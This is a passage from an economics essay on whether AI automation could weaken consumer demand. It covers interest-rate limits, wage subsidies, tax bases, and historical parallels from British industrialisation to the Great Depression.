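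Several Fed officials have worried more about too much spending than too little. St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem said it would be risky to count on future productivity to solve the current inflation problem (Axios, *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*, 2026). In November, Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said AI investment was adding to demand and inflation pressure (EconoTimes, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, 2026).

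These comments fit the early part of the boom Fornaro and Wolf describe, but they would also fit an ordinary investment boom in which nobody lost a job to AI. Barr said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, though he urged the country to prepare for "serious short-term disruptions", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects slower wage growth instead of mass unemployment. He argues that AI investment is crowding out housing and factories, which employ more people per dollar invested than data centres do.

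Warsh's argument for lower interest rates would be stronger after the investment boom. In the model, the rate that keeps the economy at full employment rises during the boom, so an early cut would add to inflation even if AI eventually delivered all the gains he hopes for.

### Could interest rates fall far enough?

The lower bound on interest rates becomes a problem after the investment boom. Fornaro and Wolf add bonds to their model, and because bonds are easy to sell, owners accept a return on them 5 percentage points lower than on machines. The central bank's inflation-adjusted rate therefore starts at only 0.5 percent. The bank needs to cut it by about 0.8 points but can cut only 0.5 before it reaches zero. In the model, that shortfall of about 0.3 points is enough to hold output to roughly 2 or 3 percent above its starting level instead of 10. Some people can't find work, and firms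 invest less.

This version gives the bank very little room to cut rates, but with inflation at 2 percent, it could easily make the 0.8-point cut. American rates were also well above zero in 2026. The Fed had held its rate steady at all five meetings by late August, according to Fox Business' *Warsh says Fed's main focus should be on prices*. Fortune (2026) reported that traders saw a 57 percent chance that it would raise the rate in September. New York Fed economists' estimate of the natural rate implies that the Fed would have about three points to cut in normal times.

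A larger fall in the labour share could use up that room. In their Liberty Street Economics post, Sophia Cho and John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, used data from 1970 to 2025 and found that a natural rate one point lower goes with a labour share about 2½ points lower. At that ratio, the three-point fall in Fornaro and Wolf's example would go with a natural rate 1.2 points lower, fairly close to the 0.8 points in their model. A fall of about 7½ points would use up three points of room, and the ten-point fall in Citrini's scenario would need four.

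These are rough extrapolations, and they infer the natural rate from the labour share. Cho and Williams model the labour share as following the natural rate, and suggest that other forces, such as productivity growth and life expectancy, may move both. If so, AI could cut the labour share without lowering the natural rate as much as the past pattern implies.

AI also pushes the natural rate up if people expect it to speed up growth. The increase would be temporary if productivity jumps once and permanent if growth stays faster. Lenzu weighs these forces against the extra saving by workers who fear for their jobs and by rich households that receive most of the gains, which pushes the rate down, and concludes that it is unclear in theory which effect is larger.

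Warsh doubts that a shortage of investment is the danger now. In August, he recalled the years when economists expected capital to sit idle for lack of good projects, and said times had changed (Warsh, 2026, *In Our Time*). The lower bound on interest rates could still matter in a recession. The Fed cut its rate by about five percentage points in each of the downturns that began in 2001 and 2007, so three points of cuts might not be enough if an ordinary recession arrived while AI was also weakening demand. The Fed could then buy bonds to push down long-term rates, as it did after 2008, but the recovery that followed was slow.

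### Ways to replace lost wages

Governments can address the cause of the weak spending by moving income back to people who spend it. Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies, in which the government pays part of each firm's wage bill and taxes owners to cover the cost.

A subsidy of 5 percent would be enough in their example. Firms would still spend 57 percent of their revenue on labour, but workers would receive 57/0.95, or 60 percent, as they did before automation. The subsidy would cost 3 percent of output. It would also make workers 5 percent cheaper to employ, slightly more than the 4.4 percent fall needed to keep everyone employed at the start, so prices would no longer have to rise. Machines do the newly automated tasks for 23 percent less than workers, so a subsidy this small wouldn't persuade firms to undo the automation.

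When the economy is already at full employment, the subsidy reduces investment in the machines that would make everyone richer, because workers consume more and the central bank raises its rate to prevent overheating. In a slump, the subsidy increases investment because firms have more customers. The model assumes that owners can't avoid the tax.

Cash payments also raise spending, and they reach people no employer wants to hire. But they don't reduce the cost of employing anyone, so they would add to inflation in the early years if the economy were already at full employment.

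Wage insurance pays people who move to a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new pay. A small American programme for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Citrini's product manager, whose pay dropped from $180,000 to $45,000, would get $67,500 a year from a scheme that paid half without a limit, but only $10,000 in total under the American limit. Wage insurance also does nothing for someone who can't find another job, so it would help least in a deep slump.

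Public ownership gives people an income from capital instead of replacing their wages. A government could buy shares in AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund and pay the returns to households, or give households the shares directly. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) like this approach in *The future of tax policy* because the payments grow automatically if AI succeeds and stay small if it doesn't.

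The fund would have to be very large to support spending on its own. In Fornaro and Wolf's boom, owners receive 47.3 units but spend 36 replacing worn-out machines, which leaves 11.3. Restoring workers' share of income to 60 percent would take 3.3 of those units, so the fund would need to own about 29 percent of the capital. Governments would have to start building the fund years before they needed it.

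### The payments of 2020

The pandemic tested how fast a government could replace lost wages. American employers cut 20.5 million jobs in April 2020, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first count, and unemployment reached 14.7 percent. Congress had passed a relief law in late March that gave most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that households' disposable income, which counts benefits and excludes taxes, rose by 12.9 percent in April.

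Within about a month of the law, the government had more than replaced the wages that households as a whole had lost. But many people suffered hardship while they waited weeks for overloaded state offices to process their claims.

During the pandemic, replacing lost income did not immediately restore spending. US consumption fell by 13.6 percent in April 2020, and households saved about a third of their disposable income, because many shops and restaurants had closed and people were avoiding those still open. In an AI slump the shops would be open, so people would probably spend much more of any income the government replaced.

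The federal deficit reached $3.1 trillion that year, about 15 percent of American output. Citrini's scenario leaves a gap of $750 billion a year on the earlier rough estimate, so the government could fill it, at least for a while. But everyone could see the pandemic, and Congress expected the payments to be temporary. AI layoffs might come gradually, with no agreement on their cause, and the lost wages might never return.

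The payments also risked raising demand too much. Consumer price inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022, partly because of broken supply chains and the war in Ukraine, and partly because households later spent the money they had received. A government that replaced wages on this scale during the inflationary early phase of automation could make inflation harder for the central bank to control.

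### Could governments that tax wages pay?

About three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most rich countries tax labour much more heavily than capital, so governments may not be able to rely on AI growth to pay for their ageing populations.

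Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most a government could raise by taxing wages:

maximum revenue ÷ output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share),

where ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when taxes cut their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent, and 44 percent when it is 57 percent. With a labour share of 5 percent it is only 4.9 percent. These are theoretical ceilings that would require very high tax rates, but they show that a moderate fall in the labour share does much less damage than a collapse.

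Tax revenue can also grow while shrinking as a share of output, because AI may raise output faster than it reduces labour's share. The table applies hypothetical tax rates of 25 percent on wages and 15 percent on owners' income to Fornaro and Wolf's example.

| | Before automation | Slump | Full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93.0 | 110 |
| Tax on wages | 15.0 | 13.3 | 15.7 |
| Tax on owners' income | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
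| Total revenue | 21.0 | 19.3 | 22.8 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 21.0% | 20.7% | 20.7% |

The shift of income towards owners barely changes revenue as a share of output, so total revenue depends mostly on whether the economy goes into a slump. It falls by 8 percent in a slump and rises by 8 percent otherwise. At full employment, the extra revenue would cover just over half the cost of restoring workers' share of income.

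The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also considers the fear exaggerated. Its *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) presents a model in which the labour share in a growing economy would have to fall from 57 to 52 percent in a single year before tax revenue dropped below its earlier level. The model is less reassuring about a slump, in which revenue falls after the labour share loses only three percentage points.

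If the labour share did collapse, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes. A steady consumption tax falls on income from every source when people spend it, and it doesn't penalise investment. They oppose taxes on robots and computing power for now because those would discourage investment, but they would accept taxes on AI services sold to consumers. Korinek is an unpaid economic adviser to the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

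Korinek and Lockwood estimate that consumption taxes alone would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to raise as much as all American taxes do now, which is about 25 percent of output.

Consumption taxes are also badly suited to a shortage of demand. In Fornaro and Wolf's boom, workers account for 85 percent of consumption, so they would pay 85 cents of each dollar raised. If the government shared the money equally among all households, workers, who make up 90 percent of households, would get back 90 cents. Each dollar of tax would move only about 5 cents from owners to workers. Korinek and Lockwood assume that people save in order to consume later, so they eventually pay the tax when they spend their wealth, but owners who value wealth for its own sake might never spend it.

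They also consider a more distant economy in which AI systems run firms and use most of the output to build more data centres and power plants. Demand need not be weak, because spending on construction counts as demand, but people could be poor. They suggest taxing the capital of these AI systems directly, at around 4 percent a year in a simple version of their model.

Governments could borrow instead of raising taxes. American federal debt held by the public already equals about a year's output, and interest on it costs roughly $1 trillion a year. The deficit is about 6 percent of output, so borrowing another 3 percent every year would increase it by about half. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report a warning that large deficits will push up the natural interest rate. They also report the opposing view of Stephen Miran, who argued as a Fed governor that tariffs and other recent fiscal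 policies were pushing it down.

Government debt is less of an obstacle in a slump caused by too much saving. Savers then have too few places to put their money, interest rates are low, and government borrowing puts idle people back to work. Debt is a bigger obstacle early in the transition, when firms also want to borrow and inflation is high, so the same payments to workers could cost much more then.

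### How policy could fail

A central bank could cause the slump even if it had plenty of room to cut interest rates. If it reacted to the early inflation by keeping rates high, it would create unemployment that a wage subsidy might have avoided. It could also mistake a falling natural rate for a steady one and keep policy too tight. In the late 1990s, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan judged that computers were raising potential output and resisted calls for higher rates, but economists couldn't confirm that he was right until years later.

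A crash in AI investment would make the choice harder. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) describes a case where AI raises costs before it raises productivity, and investors have already borrowed heavily against the expected gains. Raising interest rates to control inflation could then lower share prices and bankrupt borrowers, while keeping rates low to protect them could let inflation rise.

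If the central bank cuts interest rates in time, a slump can occur only if the natural rate falls by more than the bank can cut and the government fails to replace enough of the lost spending. The three-point fall in the labour share that Fornaro and Wolf study would probably not exhaust the available cuts in the United States today. A ten-point fall might, especially during a recession, but low interest rates would then make it cheaper for the government to borrow to replace the lost spending.

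## Did earlier waves of mechanisation starve demand?

Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that labour's share of British national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth. Nobody was trying to manage total spending, and there were severe slumps after the Napoleonic Wars. But output still grew by about 1.6 percent a year from 1800 to 1830 and by 2.3 percent a year over the next three decades.

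### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that British industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. On Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Allen called this period "Engels' pause". Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

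Allen's explanation is almost the reverse of underconsumption. Britain was short of capital because the new technology needed factories and machines and the growing towns needed houses. The shortage raised the profit rate on capital from about 10 percent a year to over 20. Wages caught up once owners had saved and built enough. If the main problem had been a lack of customers, factories would have stood idle and the profit rate should have fallen.

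Owners also spent most of what they gained. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing. Moving 10 units of income from workers to capitalists would therefore have cut consumption by only 2 units. Investment rose by more than that, from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. Under the earlier rough estimates of how Americans spend today, the same shift in income would cut consumption by 3.3 units.

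However, Allen's method can't settle whether demand was sufficient. He calculates saving from investment, and his model assumes that all saving is invested, so neither his saving figures nor his model could reveal savings that went uninvested.

Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the figures, calculating that output per worker rose by 39 percent between 1780 and 1840, not 46 percent. Estimates of real wage growth vary even more. Allen's price index gives a rise of 18 percent, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35 percent, and Gregory Clark estimates 46.5 percent, which would mean there was no pause. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing.

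Crafts objects mainly to the prices used to adjust wages. What workers can buy depends on the cost of things like bread and rent, but the labour share depends on wages relative to the price of what employers sell. Cotton cloth and other manufactured goods were getting much cheaper, so by 1840 wages bought 27 percent more of what workers consumed than in 1770, but 40 percent more of what Britain produced. Output per worker had risen by 44 percent, only slightly more than the second figure, so Crafts finds that the labour share hardly fell.

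| Percent of national income | 1800 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, Allen | 55.8 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Labour, Crafts | 55.8 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| Profits, Allen | 25.9 | 38.5 | 47.1 |
| Profits, Crafts | 25.9 | 28.3 | 31.3 |
| Land rents, both | 18.3 | 12.5 | 8.5 |

If Crafts is right, we can learn little from Britain about what happens when income shifts from wages to owners, because the losers were mostly landlords. Landlords saved about 14 percent of their income, not much less than capitalists, so a shift from one to the other would barely have changed total spending. Workers' living standards rose slowly on either account, but machines were not the only reason. The population was also growing fast, and Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries growth at that rate would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

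### The handloom weavers

An average can hide severe losses in a single trade. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe how cotton workers first gained from machines and then lost. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 hours by about 1795. The cheap yarn still needed weaving, and many spinners became weavers because the trade was easy to learn and they could work at home. Riots against spinning machines stopped after 1779. In the best years, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

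The power loom then mechanised weaving too. Handloom weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while cotton factory workers kept earning about 120 pence. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

Handloom weavers' pay collapsed long before their jobs disappeared. Their number rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, then dropped to 43,000 by 1850. Power looms are unlikely to explain all of the early fall in pay, because there were only 14,150 in 1820 and the first ones were hardly faster than handlooms. Newcomers were still crowding into weaving, and weavers had few other jobs to go to. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably helped change Ricardo's mind about machinery.

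At those rates, the weavers' combined pay fell from about £184,000 a week to £99,000, a loss of more than £4 million a year. The cotton industry could survive this because most of its customers were not weavers. Its exports grew from £0.8 million a year in the mid-1780s to £18.7 million in 1814–16, when they made up 42 percent of British exports.

Exports don't explain why spending kept up across the whole economy, since Britain was also importing far more raw cotton and other goods. Britain passed much of the gain from its machines to foreigners through lower prices, so by 1840 it had to export about 80 percent more than in 1801 to buy the same imports. The world as a whole also can't sell its extra output abroad, as a single country can.

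New kinds of work gradually helped support domestic demand. The number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 (9 percent of all families) to 649,000 in 1846 (15 percent). Acemoglu and Johnson think new kinds of work became widespread only after about 1850.

The post-war slumps overlapped with mechanisation. Economics Observatory dates the take-off in British productivity to about 1820, a time of poverty and unrest. But machines were probably still too rare to cause a general glut. Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13 percent of workers.

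### Falling prices, 1873 to 1896

Prices fell in much of the industrial world from 1873 to 1896, a period early historians called a great depression, but output grew quickly. American industry produced almost 7.5 times as much in 1900 as in 1860, according to *Not All Deflation Causes Suffering* (2022), a post on the free-market economics blog Cafe Hayek.

British workers could afford much of the extra output. Allen finds that real wages grew by 1.6 percent a year between 1860 and 1900, faster than output per worker, and that labour's share of income recovered. Cheap American grain hurt British farming but lowered food prices. Millions of Britons emigrated.

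Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish (2004), in *Good versus Bad Deflation*, tried to work out why prices fell in the United States, Britain and Germany, which all tied their money to gold. If better machines made British goods cheaper, foreigners would buy more of them and pay in gold, so Britain's money supply would grow and prices would gradually rise again. The paper therefore assumes that only changes in the money supply can move prices permanently.

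On that assumption, a shortage of money explains most of the fall in prices, while improvements in supply explain most of the growth in output. Bordo and colleagues call the deflation "primarily good", though tight money noticeably affected American output in some years. Bordo and Redish found in *Is Deflation depressing?* that tight money mattered more in Canada.

This is weaker evidence against underconsumption than it looks. The method also assumes that a drop in spending can't reduce output permanently unless it comes from the money supply, so it rules out a lasting shortage of buyers before any data are examined. And if tight money caused most of the deflation, we can learn little from the falling prices about what happens when machines produce more than people want to buy.

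Kaufmann (2020), in *Is Deflation Costly After All?*, argues that errors in price data make deflation in this period look less harmful than it was. If an index wrongly shows prices falling in a good year, that year counts as a deflation year and raises the average for deflation years. Without any correction, American industrial production grew 2.1 percentage points more slowly in deflation years than in other years. Using a second price index to catch mistakes widened the gap to 4.5 points, and allowing for errors the two indexes share widened it to 7.6. In Britain, deflation years had higher unemployment and weaker growth in consumption and investment.

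This suggests that many of the years with falling prices were also years of weak demand. It doesn't prove that deflation caused the harm, because recessions can cause prices to fall. Both findings can be true if several bad recessions interrupted a long expansion, and Bordo and colleagues note severe ones in the early 1890s.

Falling prices also hurt people in debt, even in good years. If prices fell by 2 percent a year, a farmer repaying a loan after ten years would have to sell 22 percent more grain to raise the amount he borrowed than he would have needed to sell when he took out the loan.

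### The American automation scare

American unemployment was about 3 percent at the end of the Korean War in 1953, then stayed higher after each recession. Many people blamed automation. The Ad Hoc Committee, a group of activists and academics, warned President Lyndon Johnson in *The Triple Revolution* (1964) that computers and automatic machines were breaking the link between jobs and income. In August 1964, Congress set up a commission to investigate.

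Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that weak growth in total demand had kept unemployment high, not faster technological progress. It reasoned that unemployment falls only when

growth in output > growth in productivity + growth in the labour force − decline in working hours.

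Output grew by 2.4 percent a year from 1953 to 1960. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. Machines kept improving throughout, so automation alone could not explain the earlier unemployment.

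Much of the fall in unemployment came after Congress cut taxes in early 1964, when the rate was 5.4 percent. The commission credited the tax cut and other government policies. Spending on the Vietnam War was also rising by 1965, so the tax cut doesn't explain the whole fall. This matters little for the argument about automation, because military spending is demand too. Conscription complicates the test a bit more, because it took young men out of the civilian labour force. Unemployment fell to about 3.5 percent in 1969, but by then inflation was rising.

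Commentary's *Automation and the State* had objected that even rapid growth was creating no jobs for displaced, young and unskilled workers. The commission held that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It agreed that technology helped determine who lost their jobs and where, but thought total demand mattered most for how many people were out of work and for how long.

Coal-mining employment fell by 46 percent between 1947 and 1954, and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million between 1947 and 1964, because farm productivity grew four times as fast as farm output. Many Black farm workers moved to cities just as slow growth and automation were making factory jobs scarcer. But total employment rose by more than a fifth, and white-collar work grew from 35 to 44 percent of all jobs.

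In the 1960s, governments could raise spending fast enough to keep up with productivity. But American wages were rising through these years and labour's share of income was fairly steady, so we can't learn from this episode whether a loss of wages can leave an economy with too little demand.

### Why AI could be different

In these episodes, wages sometimes stagnated for decades and some recessions were severe, but there was no lasting general shortage of buyers. The interwar years are harder to fit to this pattern, because the productivity boom of the 1920s ended in the Great Depression. Even the reassuring cases may not apply to transformative AI.

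Earlier machines spread slowly. Even on Allen's figures, the British labour share took 60 years to fall by 11 points. In Citrini's scenario, the American share falls by 10 points in four years, about 13 times as fast. Handloom weaving took 30 years to shrink by four-fifths, long enough for many weavers to stay in the trade into old age while their children learned other trades. The American commission found that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first commercial use and another five to have a large economic effect. AI software can reach millions of users within months, although companies may still take years to reorganise around it.

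Earlier machines also did a narrow range of tasks. Spinning machines couldn't weave, so cheap yarn created work for weavers. An AI agent that writes a program can often test it and write the manual too. Office work was growing when American farm and factory workers were displaced, but it is now among the work most exposed to AI. New kinds of work may still appear, but the weavers' experience suggests that they may come too late for displaced workers.

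The commission noted that the American economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 percent a year for long. If AI raised productivity by 10 percent a year, and the labour force and working hours stayed the same, output would have to grow just as fast to keep unemployment from rising. In the late 1950s, growth fell short of the required rate by 0.4 percentage points a year, so the success of the 1964 tax cut is weak evidence that governments could close a gap many times larger.

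## Did the productivity boom of the 1920s cause the Great Depression?

American output fell by 29 percent between 1929 and 1932, and by 1933 about a quarter of workers had no job. During the 1920s, factories became much more productive and owners took a growing share of income. Underconsumptionists would expect this sequence, so the Great Depression is their strongest historical case.

### The boom

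Electricity supplied just over half of factories' mechanical power in 1920 and 78 percent in 1929, according to Smiley's *The U.S. Economy in the 1920s*. Steam-powered factories had to place machines along the shafts and belts that drove them. With electric motors, managers could arrange machines to suit the work. Specialised equipment also raised productivity. A new mixer, for example, halved the labour needed to make car tyres.

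In a preliminary paper, *The Great Depression May Have Started Much Earlier Than We Thought*, Ohanian and Öztürk (2024) calculate that factory output per hour rose by 72 percent between 1919 and 1929, while real factory wages rose by only about 15 percent. From 1900 to 1919 the two had risen almost equally, by 27 and 25 percent, according to their slides, *The Great Depression May Have Started Sooner Than We Thought!* (2024). Owners' share of income reached a record 40 percent in the 1920s.

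The gap between 72 and 15 percent may exaggerate what labour lost, because real wages are adjusted for consumer prices, not the prices employers charge. Crafts raised the same problem about Britain. Smiley reports that wholesale prices fell by 45.9 percent from 1920 to 1921, while consumer prices fell by 11.3 percent. Relative to the prices factories charged, the cost of labour therefore probably rose by more than 15 percent.

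Households also borrowed much more. The table uses figures from Kumhof, Rancière and Winant (2013), in *Inequality, Leverage and Crises*.

| | Start of the boom | End of the boom |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 percent's share of income | 27.4% (1920) | 34.8% (1928) |
| Household debt as a share of GDP | 16.9% (1920) | 37.1% (1928) |
| Consumer debt, excluding mortgages, as a share of income | 4.6% (1919) | 9.3% (1929) |
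| Households buying a new car | 8.6% (1919) | 24.0% (1929) |

*How Pronounced is the U-Curve?* (Geloso, Magness and colleagues, 2022) argues that the standard estimates overstate inequality in this period. But according to Overcoming Bias' *Why Inequality Fell Then Rose*, researchers roughly agree that inequality rose until about 1930.

### Was demand weak before 1929?

Labour's share of income fell before the slump, but there is little sign that spending was too weak before then. Unemployment was 4.6 percent in 1929, slightly lower than in 1923, and output per person had grown by 2.7 percent a year since 1920.

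Borrowing may have hidden the problem. The top 5 percent's share of income rose by 7.4 percentage points. If they spent 32 cents of each extra dollar and everyone else spent 65, as in the earlier rough estimates for today, the shift would have cut consumption by about 2.4 percent of national income. Household debt rose by about 2.5 percent of GDP a year, enough to offset that loss. Some of the borrowing paid for existing houses rather than newly produced goods. Even so, borrowing on this scale could keep an economy looking healthy for years after the labour share began to fall.

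Ohanian and Öztürk argue that the 1920s economy was already depressed. They put the decade's productivity growth into a standard growth model, which predicts about twice as much investment as firms made. Output in 1929 was about 14 percent below the model's prediction, and hours worked were 19 percent below.

Ohanian and Öztürk think these gaps arose because firms learned to manage with fewer workers and machines, not because they lacked customers. Most of the gap disappears when their model includes better management. Harrison and Weder (2009) find that productivity growth alone can reproduce the path of output in the 1920s quite well.

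Better management could still have weakened demand indirectly. Factory output rose by about 65 percent, but factories' capital stock rose by only about 8 percent. When firms need few new machines, investment is less likely to replace workers' lost spending. However, Gordon (2005), in *The 1920s and the 1990s in Mutual Reflection*, argues that productivity growth encouraged an unsustainable amount of fixed investment. Both could be true, because fixed investment also includes houses, offices and power lines. Gordon's account, in which the boom led to a crash in investment, does not require a fall in the labour share.

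### Did inequality lead to too much debt?

Kumhof and colleagues formally model the argument that borrowing hid weak demand. The top 5 percent, who value wealth for its own sake like the owners in Fornaro and Wolf's model, receive a larger share of income and lend much of the extra to everyone else. The loans let other households keep spending, but their debts grow until many default and output drops.

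They built the model to match the decades before 2008, and their evidence for the 1920s is thinner. In a 1917–19 survey, new instalment debt equalled 3.0 percent of income for the top 5 percent of households and 3.8 percent for the rest. In the next comparable survey, in 1935–36, the figures were 6.8 and 10.9 percent. This fits the theory, but the second survey took place six years after the crash.

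Kumhof and colleagues also use the growth of lending to estimate the risk of a financial crisis. Their estimate for the United States more than doubles, from 1.6 percent a year in 1925 to 3.9 percent in 1929. Even so, a forecaster using this method in 1929 would have put the chance of avoiding a crisis that year at 96 percent.

Bordo and Meissner doubt that inequality caused the borrowing. Across 14 countries between 1920 and 2008, they find that credit grew when economies were expanding and interest rates were low, and that the income share of the top 1 percent did not significantly help explain that growth. They note that American families in the 1920s were borrowing to buy new products such as cars, radios and washing machines, and that lenders had found new ways to finance them. The housing boom ended in 1926, three years before the slump.

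Their account of consumer credit is persuasive because most factory workers' real wages were rising, so families weren't borrowing just to keep up their old standard of living. Their statistical test is less decisive because it holds interest rates constant. Inequality may increase borrowing by raising saving and so lowering interest rates, and the test would exclude that effect.

Other tests do find a link. Holscher, Perugini and Collie, in *Inequality, credit and financial crises*, find that private debt rose with income concentration in 18 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. Jakurti (2025), in *Wealth Inequality, Asset Price Bubbles and Financial Crises*, finds that in 18 countries from 1870 to 2020, the risk of a crisis was 3 to 8 percentage points higher when the top 1 percent's share of wealth rose unusually fast (by one standard deviation). These are correlations across many countries,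 so they can't show what happened in America in 1929.

### Why did consumers stop buying in 1930?

The economist Peter Temin argued in *Did Monetary Forces Cause the Great Depression?* (1976) that American consumption fell more in 1930 than falling income and wealth could explain. Interest rates on safe loans also fell, which Temin took as evidence that people wanted to spend less, because a shortage of money should have pushed rates up. But he could not fully explain why they wanted to.

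Christina Romer argued in *The Great Crash and the Onset of the Great Depression* (1990) that the stock market crash of October 1929 made people unsure about their future incomes, so they put off buying cars and other durable goods, which are hard to resell without a loss. They kept buying food and other goods that they would soon use up.

Olney (1999), in *Avoiding Default*, points to instalment debt. Buyers made large down payments and had little time to pay off the rest. If they missed payments, the lender could repossess the goods. Suppose a family bought a $600 car with $200 down and had paid $300 of the remaining $400. If it then defaulted, it would lose the car and the $500 it had paid. Families who feared losing their jobs therefore cut other spending to keep up their payments. Borrowers' repayments fell by only about 2 percent in 1930, while new instalment lending fell by 22 percent.

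Olney's explanation gives the boom a role, since families took on much of this debt to buy mass-produced cars. But families could have been in the same position even if wages had kept up with productivity. Romer's explanation doesn't depend on a fall in the labour share either.

### Farmers who could not leave

Five economists including Joseph Stiglitz trace the Depression to rising productivity on farms instead of in factories. In *Sectoral Imbalances and Long Run Crises*, Delli Gatti, Gallegati and colleagues (2012) describe a downward spiral:

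1. Tractors and better farming methods raise food production, but people don't want much more food, so prices fall.
2. Farmers' incomes fall.
3. Farm workers would normally move to factory jobs, but they have lost the savings they need to move.
4. Farmers buy fewer factory goods, so factories lay off workers.
5. City workers buy less food, and high unemployment discourages farm workers from moving to cities.

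Farm income before expenses fell from $13.9 billion in 1929 to $6.4 billion in 1932. Farm families' share of the population fell from 29.9 to 24.8 percent in the 1920s, but by only 1.4 points in the 1930s. Between 1931 and 1934, about 700,000 more people moved to farms than left them.

Cheap food leaves city families with more money for other things, but Delli Gatti and colleagues argue that these better-off families could wait to see whether prices stayed low before spending more, while poor farmers had to cut their spending immediately. Farmers also struggled to borrow, because 3,448 of the 5,096 banks that failed from 1930 to 1932 were in places with fewer than 2,500 people.

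These are good reasons to expect some loss of demand, but the direct effect was probably small next to the whole slump. If farmers cut their spending by the full $7.5 billion they lost, and city families spent 60 cents of each dollar they saved from cheaper food, total spending would fall by $3 billion, or about 3 percent of 1929 output. A multiplier could enlarge the loss, though other spending would have to be weak too.

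It is also hard to say whether farm prices or the wider economy fell first. Farm prices began to fall sharply in August 1929, before the stock-market crash, but Smiley dates the start of the slump to that summer, possibly as early as June. Between 1929 and 1932 the dollar value of all American output fell by 44 percent. If farm income had fallen at the same rate, it would have dropped to $7.8 billion, and that drop would have been about four-fifths as large as the actual one.

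The recession of 1920–21 is a useful comparison because farm incomes collapsed, but cities soon had jobs again and no long depression followed. Farm prices fell by 53 percent in a single year, and average net income per farm fell by more than 72 percent after inflation. Smiley attributes this to farmers expanding during the First World War and European farms then recovering. Unemployment rose from 5.2 to 8.7 percent but was back to 4.8 percent by 1923.

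### Banks, money and gold

The rival explanations give more weight to the money supply than to mechanization. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Federal Reserve for much of the damage. The New York Fed had raised its lending rate from 3.5 percent in early 1928 to 6 percent in August 1929, mainly to discourage speculation in shares. Waves of bank failures began in late 1930. Frightened depositors withdrew cash, the surviving banks cut their lending, and the money supply shrank by about a third by 1933. Friedman and Schwartz argued that the Fed could have stopped this by supplying banks with large amounts of money.

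Ben Bernanke added in 1983 that when a bank fails, its staff's knowledge of local borrowers is also lost. A reliable farmer or shopkeeper then struggles to get credit elsewhere. This helps explain why the slump lasted so long, even after interest rates on safe debt had fallen.

Falling prices made debt even more expensive. At the worst point, prices were falling by about 10 percent a year, so even an interest-free loan would have cost 11 percent in real terms. Because nominal interest rates could not fall below zero, real rates stayed far above the level needed to revive investment.

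Delli Gatti and colleagues object that Canada suffered about as much as countries with severe banking crises, although it had no significant banking problems. But Canada relied heavily on American customers, which weakens this objection. Ohanian and Öztürk point out that American output fell steeply in 1930, before the main bank failures. Bank failures therefore did not start the slump, though they could have made it much worse.

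Barry Eichengreen's *Golden Fetters* (1992) explains why the slump spread so widely. Under the gold standard, countries promised to exchange their money for gold at a fixed price. A central bank that cut interest rates risked losing its gold to countries that paid savers more. When Britain left gold in September 1931, investors feared that the United States would follow. Although the country was already in a depression, the New York Fed raised its rate from 1.5 to 3.5 percent that October to protect its gold.

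In 1985, Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs compared ten European countries and found that those that left the gold standard sooner generally recovered sooner. By 1935, industrial production was above its 1929 level in Britain but still about a quarter below it in France, which stayed on gold until 1936. The United States left in 1933, and its output was 41 percent higher in 1937 than in 1932, according to figures in Delli Gatti and colleagues' paper.

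Countries recovered without giving up their technology, which is strong evidence against the idea that machines made the Depression last so long. Their recovery doesn't show what started the slump, because easier money could raise demand regardless of what had weakened it.

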